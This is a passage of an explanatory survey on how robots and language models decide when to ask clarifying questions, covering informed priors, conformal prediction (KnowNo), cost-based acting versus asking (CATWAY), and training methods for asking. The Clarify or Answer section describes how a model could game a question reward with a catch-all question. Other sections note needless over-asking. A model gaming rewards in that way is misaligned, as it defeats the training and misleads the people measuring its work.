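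The wording also confused some people. They took the robot's uncertainty about the distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, so they moved closer than they had in the other conditions. Others stayed as far away as possible, so the average distance hardly changed (0.378 without guidance and 0.380 when the robot named the laptop). Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. Asking the user to choose between two paths would also avoid this misunderstanding, because the user would not have to guess what kind of demonstration is needed.

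### Naming the feature before a choice

In their October 2026 follow-up, Merker and colleagues keep the statement about the doubtful feature but replace the new demonstration with a choice between two paths. They also change what the robot believes before it asks, because a robot using a standard method can need several choices just to correct what it wrongly learned about a neglected feature.

The follow-up replaces these beliefs with an *informed prior*, which depends, for each feature, on what the robot has concluded about the demonstrations. The weights in this example are invented, and the number after each ± is a standard deviation.

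| Feature | Estimate from the demonstrations | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cup upright, well demonstrated | 0.60 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.10 |
| Distance to laptop, neglected | 0.05 ± 0.10 | No preference for any weight |
| Distance to apple, probably irrelevant | 0.20 ± 0.10 | 0 ± 0.10 |

The robot keeps what it learned about the cup's angle and discards what it seemed to learn about the laptop. It also pulls the apple's weight towards zero, more strongly when GPT-5.2 votes more consistently that the apple is irrelevant. Most of the remaining uncertainty is now about the laptop, so when the robot chooses questions by information gain, it shows paths that differ in their distance from the laptop.

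The researchers tested this prior in simulation on the coffee task and on a similar task with a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Across 20 combinations of one or two neglected features, the informed prior produced average rewards 13.0% higher than the standard method after five choices and 11.3% higher after ten. The robot did not tell the user which feature was in doubt, so the gains came entirely from the prior. A version that only pulled the irrelevant weights towards zero improved less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about neglected features.

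When the robot names a feature, it makes a strong *attention assumption*, which is that the user will compare the paths on that feature alone. The robot sets β to zero for every other feature, so only the weight on the laptop feature affects the predicted choice. If the two paths are equally far from the laptop, the answer provides no information, however much the paths differ in other ways.

The follow-up included a study with 12 people. The robot used either the informed prior or the standard one, and it either named the doubtful feature or did not. Participants tried all four combinations, making ten choices for each of two tasks. The doubtful feature was the laptop in one task and the person in the other, as in the May study.

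Both the informed prior and naming the feature significantly improved the learned reward. Each helped about equally on its own, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate gains. Naming the feature also reduced the average workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100, while the prior made no difference. Participants understood the purpose of the choices better when the feature was named, but they did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and did not significantly prefer those conditions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features themselves.

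Choosing between paths also takes less physical effort than guiding an arm. Participants who chose between paths after the robot named a feature rated the physical demand at 3.8 out of 100, while participants in the May study who gave demonstrations after the same kind of statement rated it at 31.7. Overall workload was also lower for those who chose between paths (17.4 against 24.2), though not significantly. Both comparisons are between separate groups of people.

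Participants in the October study watched the paths in a simulator because arbitrary movements by a real arm would be unsafe. A robot that showed only safe examples would have few chances to learn what people reject. A feature question doesn't have this limitation, since the robot can ask, without moving the coffee, whether it may pass over the laptop.

### Why naming one feature can hide trade-offs

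The attention assumption makes choices easier to interpret, but it also prevents the robot from learning how the named feature trades off against the others. In the earlier example, one path is far from the laptop and close to the person, and the other is close to the laptop and far from the person. A user asked to focus on the laptop may choose the first path because it is farther from the laptop, but they might have chosen the second if they had also been thinking about the person. Since the robot assumes that the user ignored the person, the answer can't change its estimate of how much distance from the person matters.

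The robot's limit on the overall size of the weights makes the problem worse. The sum of their squares can't exceed 1, so when one weight grows, the others may have to shrink. Suppose the robot starts with weights of 0.8 for keeping the cup upright and 0.6 for distance to the person, and repeated choices raise the laptop's weight from zero. If the other two shrink in proportion, they change as follows:

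| Distance to laptop | Cup upright | Distance to person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

In the last row, the laptop matters more than three times as much as the person, although the user never compared the two. The robot might then pass close to the person to give the laptop more room.

Similarly, in the simulations, when one feature was in doubt and the robot named it before every choice, the learned reward rose quickly and then declined. With two features in doubt, naming them worked about as well as not naming them, perhaps because users could still compare the two with each other. When the robot used the standard prior, naming the right features eventually led to worse results than not naming any.

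People in the October study did better when the robot named the feature, even after ten choices with only one feature in doubt. This may be because real people, unlike the simulated user, find it hard to weigh every feature at once and so benefit more from guidance. The participants may also have kept the other features in mind despite the instruction. The study ended after ten choices, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would have lasted.

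Merker and colleagues propose naming more features as the robot becomes more certain about the first one. The robot would also need suitable paths to show. In a demonstration with a knife, a stove and a cat, few of the stored paths stayed well away from both the stove and the cat, so there were few comparisons that could teach the robot to balance the two.

### Which form suits which unknown

When it is unclear whether a feature matters, the robot should usually ask, as long as the feature is noticeable and easy to name. A truthful answer can replace many choices between concrete cases. To learn which direction is better, or how much of one feature the user would give up for another, the robot should show concrete cases. If a feature is hard to describe, the robot can name and demonstrate it at the same time, as people did when they asked about grips.

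The coffee robot could sensibly start by asking whether the laptop matters, and then name it while showing a few pairs of paths that differ mainly in their distance from it. The robot could then stop directing attention to the laptop and show pairs in which the path farther from the laptop passes closer to the person. This would combine the two-stage version that Merker and colleagues suggested in May with their October proposal to broaden the user's attention. Neither study tested the full sequence.

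The two studies with 12 people support only part of this advice. Because every participant tried every condition, even a small sample could reveal large and consistent effects, such as the better rewards in October, but it can't rule out smaller differences. For example, if five out of 12 people prefer a method, the share in a wider population could plausibly be between about 15% and 72%.

More participants would not remove every limitation. Everyone in the October experiment started from the same simulated demonstrations, so its results depend on two particular gaps in the robot's knowledge. In both the May and October experiments, the robot always named the right feature, and the researchers told participants that all four features mattered. The experiments therefore tested whether people can direct their attention to a known goal, not whether they can say if a feature matters to them.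 GATE offers better evidence on that point, because people's yes-or-no answers about their own tastes improved the predictions.

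## Robots that ask for help when their plan is uncertain

The coffee robot scores whole paths with a reward function, and its questions are about that function's weights. Many other robots use a language model as a planner to turn an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" into the next action. If there are two bowls on the counter, the planner has to pick one or ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical rule for deciding when to ask. With this method, called KnowNo, someone sets an acceptable error rate in advance, such as 15%, and the robot asks for help as often as it must to stay within that rate.

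### From an instruction to a question

Suppose one bowl is plastic and the other is metal. KnowNo works as follows:

1. The language model reads the instruction, a list of the objects in view and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave or putting the metal bowl in.
2. The program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", then shuffles the choices and labels them A to E.
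3. The program asks the model for the letter of the correct option and records the probability that the model gives to each letter.
4. It keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold. These options form the *prediction set*.
5. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the user to choose. A user who chooses the unlisted option supplies the right action, and a user who finds no right answer in the set stops the robot.

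The multiple-choice format avoids a bias against long answers by comparing the probabilities of single letters. A model's probability for a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so longer sentences tend to score lower regardless of meaning. In simulated tasks with vague numbers, where the options varied most in length, KnowNo asked for help in 79% of cases. Two versions that scored whole sentences asked every time, even though one of them corrected for length.

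When the user answers "the plastic one", the robot learns which material the bowl should be, which the instruction left out. But the answer doesn't include the reason for the choice, and KnowNo has no reward function to update, so the robot could ask the same question when it gets a similar instruction the next day. The unlisted option can show that the list is incomplete, but not what is missing from it.

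### How calibration sets the threshold

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of options with a chosen error rate. It requires calibration cases, which are example scenes with the right option already marked by a person. For each case, the program runs the first three steps above and calculates a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the right option, so a high score means the model did badly.

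With 19 calibration cases and an error rate of 15%, the program sorts the 19 scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 17. (If the result isn't a whole number, it rounds up.) Suppose the 17th smallest score is 0.70. The threshold is then 1 − 0.70 = 0.30, and the robot treats two new scenes like this:

| | Plastic bowl | Metal bowl | Other three options together | Options kept | Robot's response |
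|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scene | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 2 | Asks which bowl |
| Second scene | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1 | Uses the plastic bowl |

At an error rate of 5%, the threshold would depend on the 19th smallest score, which is the worst in the list. If that score were 0.90, the threshold would drop to 0.10, and the robot would ask for help in the second scene too.

The guarantee assumes that the new scene comes from the same source as the calibration scenes, so that any of the 20 scenes, including the new one, could just as well have been the new one. Statisticians call this exchangeability. The new scene's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. In the first 17 places, it is no higher than the 17th smallest calibration score, so the right option is in the set. The chance of that is 17/20, or 85%.

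If the right option is the only one in the set, the robot carries it out. If it is one of several, the robot asks the user, who picks it. The plan fails only if the right option is missing, so the success rate is at least as high as the coverage, which is how often the set contains the right option.

This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model gives the right options low probabilities during calibration, which lowers the threshold, so the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E whatever they contained. The plans still met the 85% target, but the robot needed help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

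The 85% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the coverage from any one small set can be much lower. With 19 cases, about one set in nine would give a threshold whose true coverage is below 75%. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and adjusted the calculation so that the guarantee holds for 99% of calibration sets. By their formula, guaranteeing 85% requires aiming for about 89%, so the robot asks some extra questions.

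### Plans with several steps

Calibrating each step separately would not guarantee the same coverage over a longer task. If each step's set included the right action 85% of the time and errors were independent, all three sets in a three-step task would include the right action only 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. Each action also changes what the robot sees next, so the steps of a task are not independent samples from the same distribution.

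KnowNo treats each task as a single calibration case and scores it by its worst step, where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. If the model gave the right actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.75, the score is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. KnowNo calculates one probability threshold from these scores and applies it at every step. With an allowed error rate of 15%, the set of actions that meet the threshold includes the right one at every step in at least 85% of tasks. Because the worst step sets the score, the threshold is lower than it would be for a single step, so the robot asks for help more often.

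When a task has several acceptable actions, such as bringing either of two colas, the set only has to include one of them.

### The experiments of 2023

Ren and colleagues first simulated an arm that moved coloured blocks and bowls, giving it three kinds of vague instruction and aiming for 85% success with each. The robot asked for help in 18% of cases when the instruction was vague about an object's attributes (such as "receptacle" for a bowl), 79% when it was vague about number ("a few blocks") and 69% when it was vague about position ("next to"). Across the three settings, KnowNo stayed closer to the target success rate than any of the alternatives, which included asking the model directly whether it was certain.

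The main alternative, Simple Set, uses the same probabilities but treats them as accurate. It adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability passes a target such as 0.85. For the tests on real robots, the researchers tuned Simple Set to make as many correct plans as KnowNo so they could compare how much help each one needed.

| Robot | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Trials with a request for help |
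|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

The sorting robot put toy food on one of two plates according to what a simulated person liked. Its prompt included only some of that person's preferences, so most trials contained at least one item that it had no good basis for placing. Asking for help raised its success rate from 38% to 74%, but it asked in almost every trial and at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for Simple Set. The kitchen robot fetched and put away objects, and its instructions ranged from clear requests to ones that didn't say which drawer to use.

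Ren and colleagues report that KnowNo needs 10% to 24% less help overall than methods that offer no guarantee. The savings were largest in simulation, at certain success levels, when the instructions were most ambiguous. These gains are useful but much smaller than the difference between asking and never asking.

### What the guarantee takes for granted

The kitchen robot made correct plans in 87% of trials but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers the plan and assumes that the robot can identify objects correctly and carry the plan out. The sorting robot's detector often confused peanut butter with a meat patty, so the researchers kept such items out of the same scene. In someone's home, these items could appear together, and the robot could calculate a valid prediction set for the wrong food.

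Users also have to answer accurately, and the researchers assumed in their experiments that users always did. The kitchen robot asked for help in 67% of trials, so if one answer in ten were wrong, its rate of correct plans could fall by up to 6.7 percentage points, to about 80%. Most of the later systems also rely on the assumption that users always answer accurately.

The remaining condition is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Derner (2026) points out in *CATWAY* that the guarantee does not hold when the domain changes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that exchangeability is less plausible when a system makes a series of decisions. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen could meet different objects, users and ways of speaking in a family's home. Someone would have to collect and label new cases there. In Ren and colleagues' work, this took about an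 hour and a half for 400 single-step cases and four hours for multi-step tasks.

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested KnowNo on a harder set of kitchen instructions. They wrote 1,000 pairs of instructions, each with one clear version and one ambiguous version. For example, in a kitchen with several mugs, one instruction asks the robot to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" and the other says only "a mug". On KnowNo's original data, they roughly reproduced the published results: KnowNo succeeded in 79% of cases and asked for help in 85%, compared with 87% and 86% in the original paper. On the new instructions, KnowNo never asked for help when it used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. With two smaller Llama models from Meta, it asked about half the time, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous.

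Ivanova and colleagues blame overconfident probabilities, but calibration is supposed to correct for those by lowering the threshold. Their main measure of success counts how many expected keywords appear in the options the robot kept, which is different from coverage. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the guarantee failed, though they do show that the size of the prediction set was a very poor sign of ambiguity.

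The same study suggests that some questions are unnecessary even when the instruction is ambiguous. It separates cases that depend on the user's preference, such as which mug to use, from cases that common sense or safety should settle. By that standard, a robot with basic knowledge of microwaves should use the plastic bowl without asking, although Ivanova and colleagues are more tolerant of obvious questions when safety is involved.

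### Why an average can hide failures

Even when every assumption holds, 85% coverage overall does not mean 85% coverage for each kind of instruction. Here is an invented example:

| What the instruction leaves vague | Share of instructions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Which object | 70% | 97% |
| How many objects | 30% | 57% |
| All instructions | 100% | 85% |

The robot meets its target, but a user who often says "a few" will find it unreliable. In their simulations, Ren and colleagues avoided this by calibrating separately for each kind of ambiguity. In practice, this would require enough labelled cases of every kind and a robot that could recognise which kind of instruction it had received. It also wouldn't help with kinds of ambiguity that nobody had thought to label.

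Coverage can also differ between cases where the robot asks and cases where it acts alone. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) tested KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen tasks that included safety hazards. The prediction set contained what the user wanted in 84.5% of cases, close to the 85% target. But when KnowNo acted without asking, its choice was wrong or overconfident 35.3% of the time, so a user who assumed it was 85% reliable in those cases would have trusted it too much.

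### Reasoning before the multiple-choice question

Liang and colleagues kept the calibration and tried to improve the scores that go into it. They gave a language model 400 example tasks with the valid options marked and had it explain why those options were valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program adds the three most similar examples to the prompt, and the model reasons about the new case before scoring the options. They also tested a version without calibration, in which the model lists the options it considers valid.

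| | KnowNo | Introspective planning, calibrated | Introspective planning, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options included what the user wanted | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Robot asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Robot asked although the task was clear | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Wrong or overconfident when it didn't ask | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Options were exactly the valid ones | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

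With the retrieved examples, the robot asked far fewer needless questions and still met its target. The last row matters because a robot can ask the wrong question. If the user wants a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite and an apple, that counts as a success under KnowNo's original measures.

The uncalibrated version did better still on every measure of accuracy, so calibration based on letter probabilities may make the questions worse for a planner that reasons well. But the uncalibrated version has no guarantee and no setting that lets the user demand fewer errors. Introspective planning doesn't relax any of the guarantee's assumptions. Its main drawback is that it needs an extra set of labelled examples, although about 100 gave satisfactory results.

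Other researchers have also kept the guarantee and tried to improve the scores. *LBAP* (2024) accounts for whether each action is feasible. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives each robot in a team its own prediction set, so the user can tell which robot needs help. It still assumes that the robots' skills work.

In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) trained the planner itself to produce smaller sets of candidate actions. They penalised a small Gemma model whenever its set contained both the right action and another one. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the robot asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training, and coverage stayed at 98.7%. The method required 4,000 missions for training and 400 for calibration.

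They then tested the trained model on 80 missions with new objects and a new layout, without recalibrating it. Coverage was 98.1%. This is encouraging but proves little about unfamiliar homes, because the types of mission were the same as before and the original coverage was far enough above the target that it could have fallen somewhat and still met it.

The grid-world missions, such as picking up the yellow ball, were also clear, so the robot asked for help because it had trouble choosing a move, not because it doubted what the user wanted. KnowNo's prediction sets don't distinguish these two problems either. A set with two options could mean that the instruction left out a feature or that the model is bad at the task, and a clarifying question would be the natural remedy only in the first case.

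### When the robot can't see or do what the plan requires

Newer systems often plan with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *CPNav* (2026), for example, applies conformal prediction directly to such a model's scores for the next move as a robot searches for an object in unfamiliar surroundings. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) measures uncertainty about what is in the image separately from uncertainty about what to do. If the uncertainty is about the image, the robot can look again, which is more useful than asking the user what they want.

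*Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) notes that robots can't ask for help with misunderstandings or recognition errors that they fail to detect. In its approach, the user presses a button to prompt a new plan, so the user has to notice the mistake.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. Their robot generates ten possible movements and uses a learned simulator to predict the result of each. Gemini describes the predicted results, and the program groups identical descriptions and adds "none of the above" as an option. A vision-language model scores the options, and conformal prediction selects which ones to keep. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks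 a person to correct its movements by remote control, and later trains on the correction.

The system also makes the missing feature explicit. Given "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the model first lists what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then scores the movements under each one. If all ten movements put the block in the right-hand hole and the model assigns a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" gets a probability of about 10%. When the researchers had the model score the movements directly, the scores tended not to account for the possibility that the user was left-handed.

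Yuan and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a real robot arm, with 80 calibration cases and a target of 85%. Clarifying questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by about 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version that never asked, a difference of only three of the 20 ambiguous trials per task.

The researchers measured human effort as the share of steps at which a person intervened, counting each clarifying question as one step. In a task with a cup, the share was 0.06 when the robot asked clarifying questions, 0.10 when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 0.16 when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its controller disagreed. In a harder task with a block, the shares were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26. Clarifying questions required only slightly less intervention than a watching person in the block task, but the measure leaves out the effort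 of watching.

In exchange, the guarantee now assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would really do. If the simulator predicts that the cup will land in the bin but the cup falls on the floor, the guarantee doesn't cover the error. The simulator for the real arm needed 350 recorded movements, and the researchers have to recalibrate the system each time they retrain the robot.

### When some mistakes are worse than others

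KnowNo decides whether to ask by counting options, so putting a cola in the wrong drawer and heating a metal bowl count as the same mistake. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) moves away from a single measure of uncertainty by scoring ambiguity, hallucination and conflicts in meaning separately, and its robot can reject an instruction as well as ask about it. Derner's CATWAY goes further and derives the decision from the cost of each error. It sorts instructions into four conditions and gives each response a penalty:

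| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The robot estimates the probability of each condition and picks the response with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose it is 85% sure that an instruction is clear. If the other 15% is the chance that the instruction is ambiguous, carrying it out has an expected penalty of 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 and asking has one of 0.85, so the robot goes ahead. If the 15% is instead the chance that the instruction is unsafe, carrying it out has an expected penalty of 3.0 and asking has one of 0.85 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.15. The robot then asks, although it is just as confident as before, because the possible harm is greater. Refusing has an expected penalty above 3 in both cases.

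CATWAY also avoids KnowNo's need for the probabilities of a model's answers, which many current commercial models don't provide. Yuan and colleagues chose an older Gemini model to score the options because it still provided them. Derner instead has the model classify each instruction ten times and rate how ambiguous, impossible or risky it is, then combines the votes and ratings into probabilities. This takes 11 model outputs for each decision instead of one. The ratings are needed because the ten votes are often unanimous, which gives no indication of uncertainty. In two of six model set-ups, a version that used only the votes never carried out a clear instruction.

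Derner fitted CATWAY on household instructions and then tested it without further changes, using three small models. On new household instructions, its average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a plain prompt, a prompt that included the penalties, and a robot planner with no safeguard. CATWAY was significantly better in all 18 household comparisons. In two unfamiliar settings, a factory cell and a mobile robot, it was significantly better in only nine of 18 comparisons, though never significantly worse. Calibration can therefore carry over to a new setting to some extent, but how well is not guaranteed.

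CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, but with that many cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The tests used only written scenes and decisions, so they don't show what would happen if a robot misidentified or dropped an object.

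## Training models to ask when something is missing

KnowNo and CATWAY leave the language model unchanged and add a rule for when the robot should ask. Developers can also train the model itself to ask. Many models need such training because they answer unclear questions without mentioning the ambiguity, even when they can detect it.

### Detecting ambiguity without asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. Six models came from OpenAI (the newest was GPT-4.1), two were versions of Claude 3.5, and two were versions of Qwen2.5.

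In one test, the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous. Nine of the ten identified between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, while GPT-4 identified only 15%. In another test, the models received the questions as a user might ask them, and they nearly always answered without asking for clarification. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, did so in at most about 5% of ambiguous cases. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the models ask even less, although a passage about one film can't show whether the user meant that film.

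The first test probably overstates how well the models detect ambiguity. Several of them also labeled most of the clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a tendency to use that label. Even allowing for this, the gap between detecting ambiguity and asking about it is large. But these models are old, and newer ones can ask too many questions, as GPT-5.2 did in the dress-shopping trial. Training therefore has to teach a model to ask, but also which questions to ask and when to stop.

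### How rewards for answers discourage questions

Su and Cardie suggest that models learn from their rewards to answer instead of asking. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of single replies, and a rater may well prefer a reply that gives an answer over one that asks a question. Su and Cardie didn't test this explanation, but *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which training on human ratings was associated with fewer follow-up questions.

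Suppose 70% of people who ask "Who played Annie?" mean the 1982 film. Raters give 1 point for the answer they wanted, 0 for any other answer, and 0.3 for a clarifying question, because they don't have an answer yet. Naming the 1982 actress earns 0.7 points on average, so the model learns to do that every time. If the raters instead scored the response only at the end of the conversation, the clarifying question would lead to the right answer for everyone. Even with 0.1 points off for the extra turn, it would earn 0.9.

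### Rewarding questions that lead to a better answer

STaR-GATE rewards a question based on what follows it. During training, a small Mistral model, the questioner, receives a request, such as one for a pasta recipe. Mixtral plays the user and answers the questioner based on a written description of a person. GPT-4 receives the same description and writes an ideal reply to the request.

The questioner holds ten short conversations for each combination of request and person. The researchers keep the conversation after which the original questioner assigns the highest probability to GPT-4's ideal reply. If the person is vegetarian, for instance, a conversation that covers diet makes a vegetarian recipe more probable. The researchers then train the questioner on the conversations they kept and repeat the process.

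After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final reply to the original model's in 72% of cases. Much of this gain seems to come from better use of the answers rather than better questions. When the original model wrote both final replies, the trained model's questions led to the preferred reply only 57% of the time, and after a third round the advantage disappeared.

Training also has to preserve the model's ability to answer. When Andukuri and colleagues trained the model only on questions, it kept asking them when it should have answered. When they trained it on GPT-4's ideal replies, it began to invent facts about users, because those replies used details that had never come up in the conversation. The approach that worked was to train the model on its own replies.

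STaR-GATE discards the nine weaker conversations. *TO-GATE* uses the worst of them as a counterexample, again with Mixtral as the user. After some ordinary training on good conversations, it applies a method called direct preference optimisation, which is based on the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(good over bad) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(g − b)))

Here g is the natural logarithm of the factor by which this stage of training has multiplied the probability of the good conversation's questions, and b is the same quantity for the bad conversation's questions. Both start at zero, so the formula starts at 0.5, and training raises it. If the good questions become twice as probable and the bad ones half as probable, g − b is 1.39. With the paper's β of 0.1, the formula gives 0.53.

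TO-GATE's replies beat the original model's in 83.2% of comparisons, against 73.8% for STaR-GATE. Training only on the contrast between good and bad conversations, without the ordinary training beforehand, reached 61.3%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons too, and the order of the replies affected its verdicts. TO-GATE won 89.9% of the time in one order and 76.3% in the other. The averages cover both orders, but the judge is still imprecise for measuring a gain of nine points. The test also used only ten invented people.

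### Learning a sequence of questions

Training doesn't need a reward if the model has good questions to copy. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, generate such questions in two stages. First, Gemini 2.0 sorts a written profile of someone's taste in films from general to specific and writes a question about each part. A program then deletes the parts one by one, starting with the most specific. In one example, it deletes a limited interest in animated musicals, then the favourite directors, then the preferred humour, and so on, ending with the genres.

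The second stage works in reverse, training a small Gemma model to read an incomplete profile and write the question that would recover the next part. The model learns to ask about genre and period first, then directors, and finally details such as special effects. Keeping earlier questions in the profile alongside the answers also made the trained model repeat itself less. People had complained about repetition in GPT-4's interviews.

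To test the model, the researchers let it ask up to ten questions and compared the rebuilt profile with the original. The overlap in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.40 before training to 0.68 after. A second Gemma model played the user, and it was unusually good at answering the questions because it had trained on the same generated ones. The trained questioner also did better than the untrained one when an ordinary Gemini model played the user.

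However, the model may not need to rebuild a whole profile, because someone choosing a film for tonight may care about only one or two parts of it. The model also asks its questions in a fixed order, regardless of how much each answer would change the recommendation. If the viewer in the example mainly wanted to avoid animated musicals, the model would tend to ask about that last.

### Rewarding the question itself

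When a model is rewarded only for its final answer, it is hard to tell which of its questions helped. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) rewards each question directly. Its Qwen model books hotels, restaurants and trains for a simulated user. The reward depends on the quality of the question and on whether the model marks its reasoning and question in the required format. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the user and also judges question quality by criteria such as relevance, clarity and whether the question moves the task forward.

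Training raised the share of completed tasks from 25.6% to 46.2%, although the reward didn't depend on completing them. The average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Acikgoz and colleagues also tried a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which trained the model to prefer successful conversations over failed ones that left out the clarifying questions. That model completed 45.7% of tasks, so the judge's detailed scores added little beyond what the model could learn from examples of tasks failing when it didn't ask.

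The reward doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, and only replies that contain a question can earn the points for quality. The shorter conversations suggest that the model didn't exploit this in the test. However, the training and test conversations came from the same collection, so the model might still ask unnecessary questions in a different setting. The questions also grew steadily longer during training. Acikgoz and colleagues take this as a sign of richer questions, but it could also mean that the judge gives longer questions higher scores.

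Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, build the reward from simpler checks. Their system answers questions about photographs when the answer depends on something outside the picture. One user is driving in the left lane and asks whether this is allowed, which depends on the country. One model decides whether to ask, and another learns to write the question from this reward:

| What the reward checks | Points |
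|---|---|
| The text ends with a question mark and has fewer than 50 words | +0.5, otherwise −0.5 |
| It has a specific form, such as a choice between options, and contains a keyword for the missing kind of information, such as "country" | +0.3 for both, +0.1 for one, −0.1 for neither |
| The user's reply changes the system's final answer | +0.5, otherwise −0.3 |
| It shares few words with the user's original question | +0.3, falling to −0.3 for a near copy |
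| It resembles a reference question that people have checked | 0 to 1, as rated by GPT-4o |

A model could collect many of these points without looking at the photograph. For example, the invented question "Which country, time, direction, speed or person do you mean?" contains a keyword for each of the five kinds of missing information in the data, so it would earn 1.1 points from form, keywords and novelty every time. If the user's reply changed the system's answer, the question would earn another 0.5, even if the answer changed from right to wrong.

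A sensible question can lose points in the same way. Suppose the system has guessed that driving on the left is allowed and asks which country the user is in. If the user says Britain, the answer stays the same and the question loses 0.3 points, even though it turned a guess into a justified answer. Only the comparison with the reference question would then favour it over the catch-all.

Cao and colleagues were aware of the risk, so they judged the final answers separately and reviewed some of the questions themselves. They rated the quality of the largest model's questions at 0.50 with prompting and 0.88 after training. The final answers improved less, from 32% to 47% correct in a small sample they checked by hand, so a good question often didn't lead to a correct answer.

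Learning what to ask also carried over to new data better than learning when to ask. On ClearVQA, a collection with other kinds of ambiguity, the questions written after training still scored well on the automatic measure. But the model that decided whether to ask was right only 53% of the time, little better than chance, and it asked too often.

### Learning when to stop

Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, turn the decision to ask into a game. A customer in a shop asks something like "What size is that jacket?", and the model has to identify the object the customer means. It is given the conversation and a list of possible objects, with their brands, prices, sizes and positions but not their colours. At each turn, the model can ask about one attribute or name an object, and it can ask at most three questions. It gains 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for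 a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. The customer's replies are scripted and always truthful.

The untrained model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It scored 0.486 points on average, less than the 0.584 it would have scored by never asking.

The model hardly asked any clarifying questions, although those figures suggest that it asked them at the wrong times. Its prompt only told it to respond as a shopping assistant, and the researchers counted any reply that ended with a question mark as a question. In a separate set of 960 cases, 368 of its first replies counted as questions. Of these, 234 were offers, such as to add an item to the cart, and only six asked which object the customer meant. Better instructions helped somewhat. When the model had to ask exactly one question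 every time, it scored 0.684 points.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained the same model in four ways. The supervised version copies an ideal player that already knows the right object and always asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining ones. The other three start from the supervised version and use reinforcement learning, which means that they learn from the points they earn:

- GRPO plays each case four times and reinforces the attempts that score above their average. Every turn in an attempt gets the same credit, so a useless question can share the credit for a good one.
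- ArCHer trains a second component to estimate how many points each possible move will lead to.
- BACE leaves the supervised model's writing unchanged. It keeps a list of the objects that the answers haven't ruled out, and trains only a small component that chooses between the model's proposed question and its proposed answer.

| | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO | ArCHer | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
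| Asked when no question was needed | 51.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Didn't ask when the request was ambiguous | 73.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
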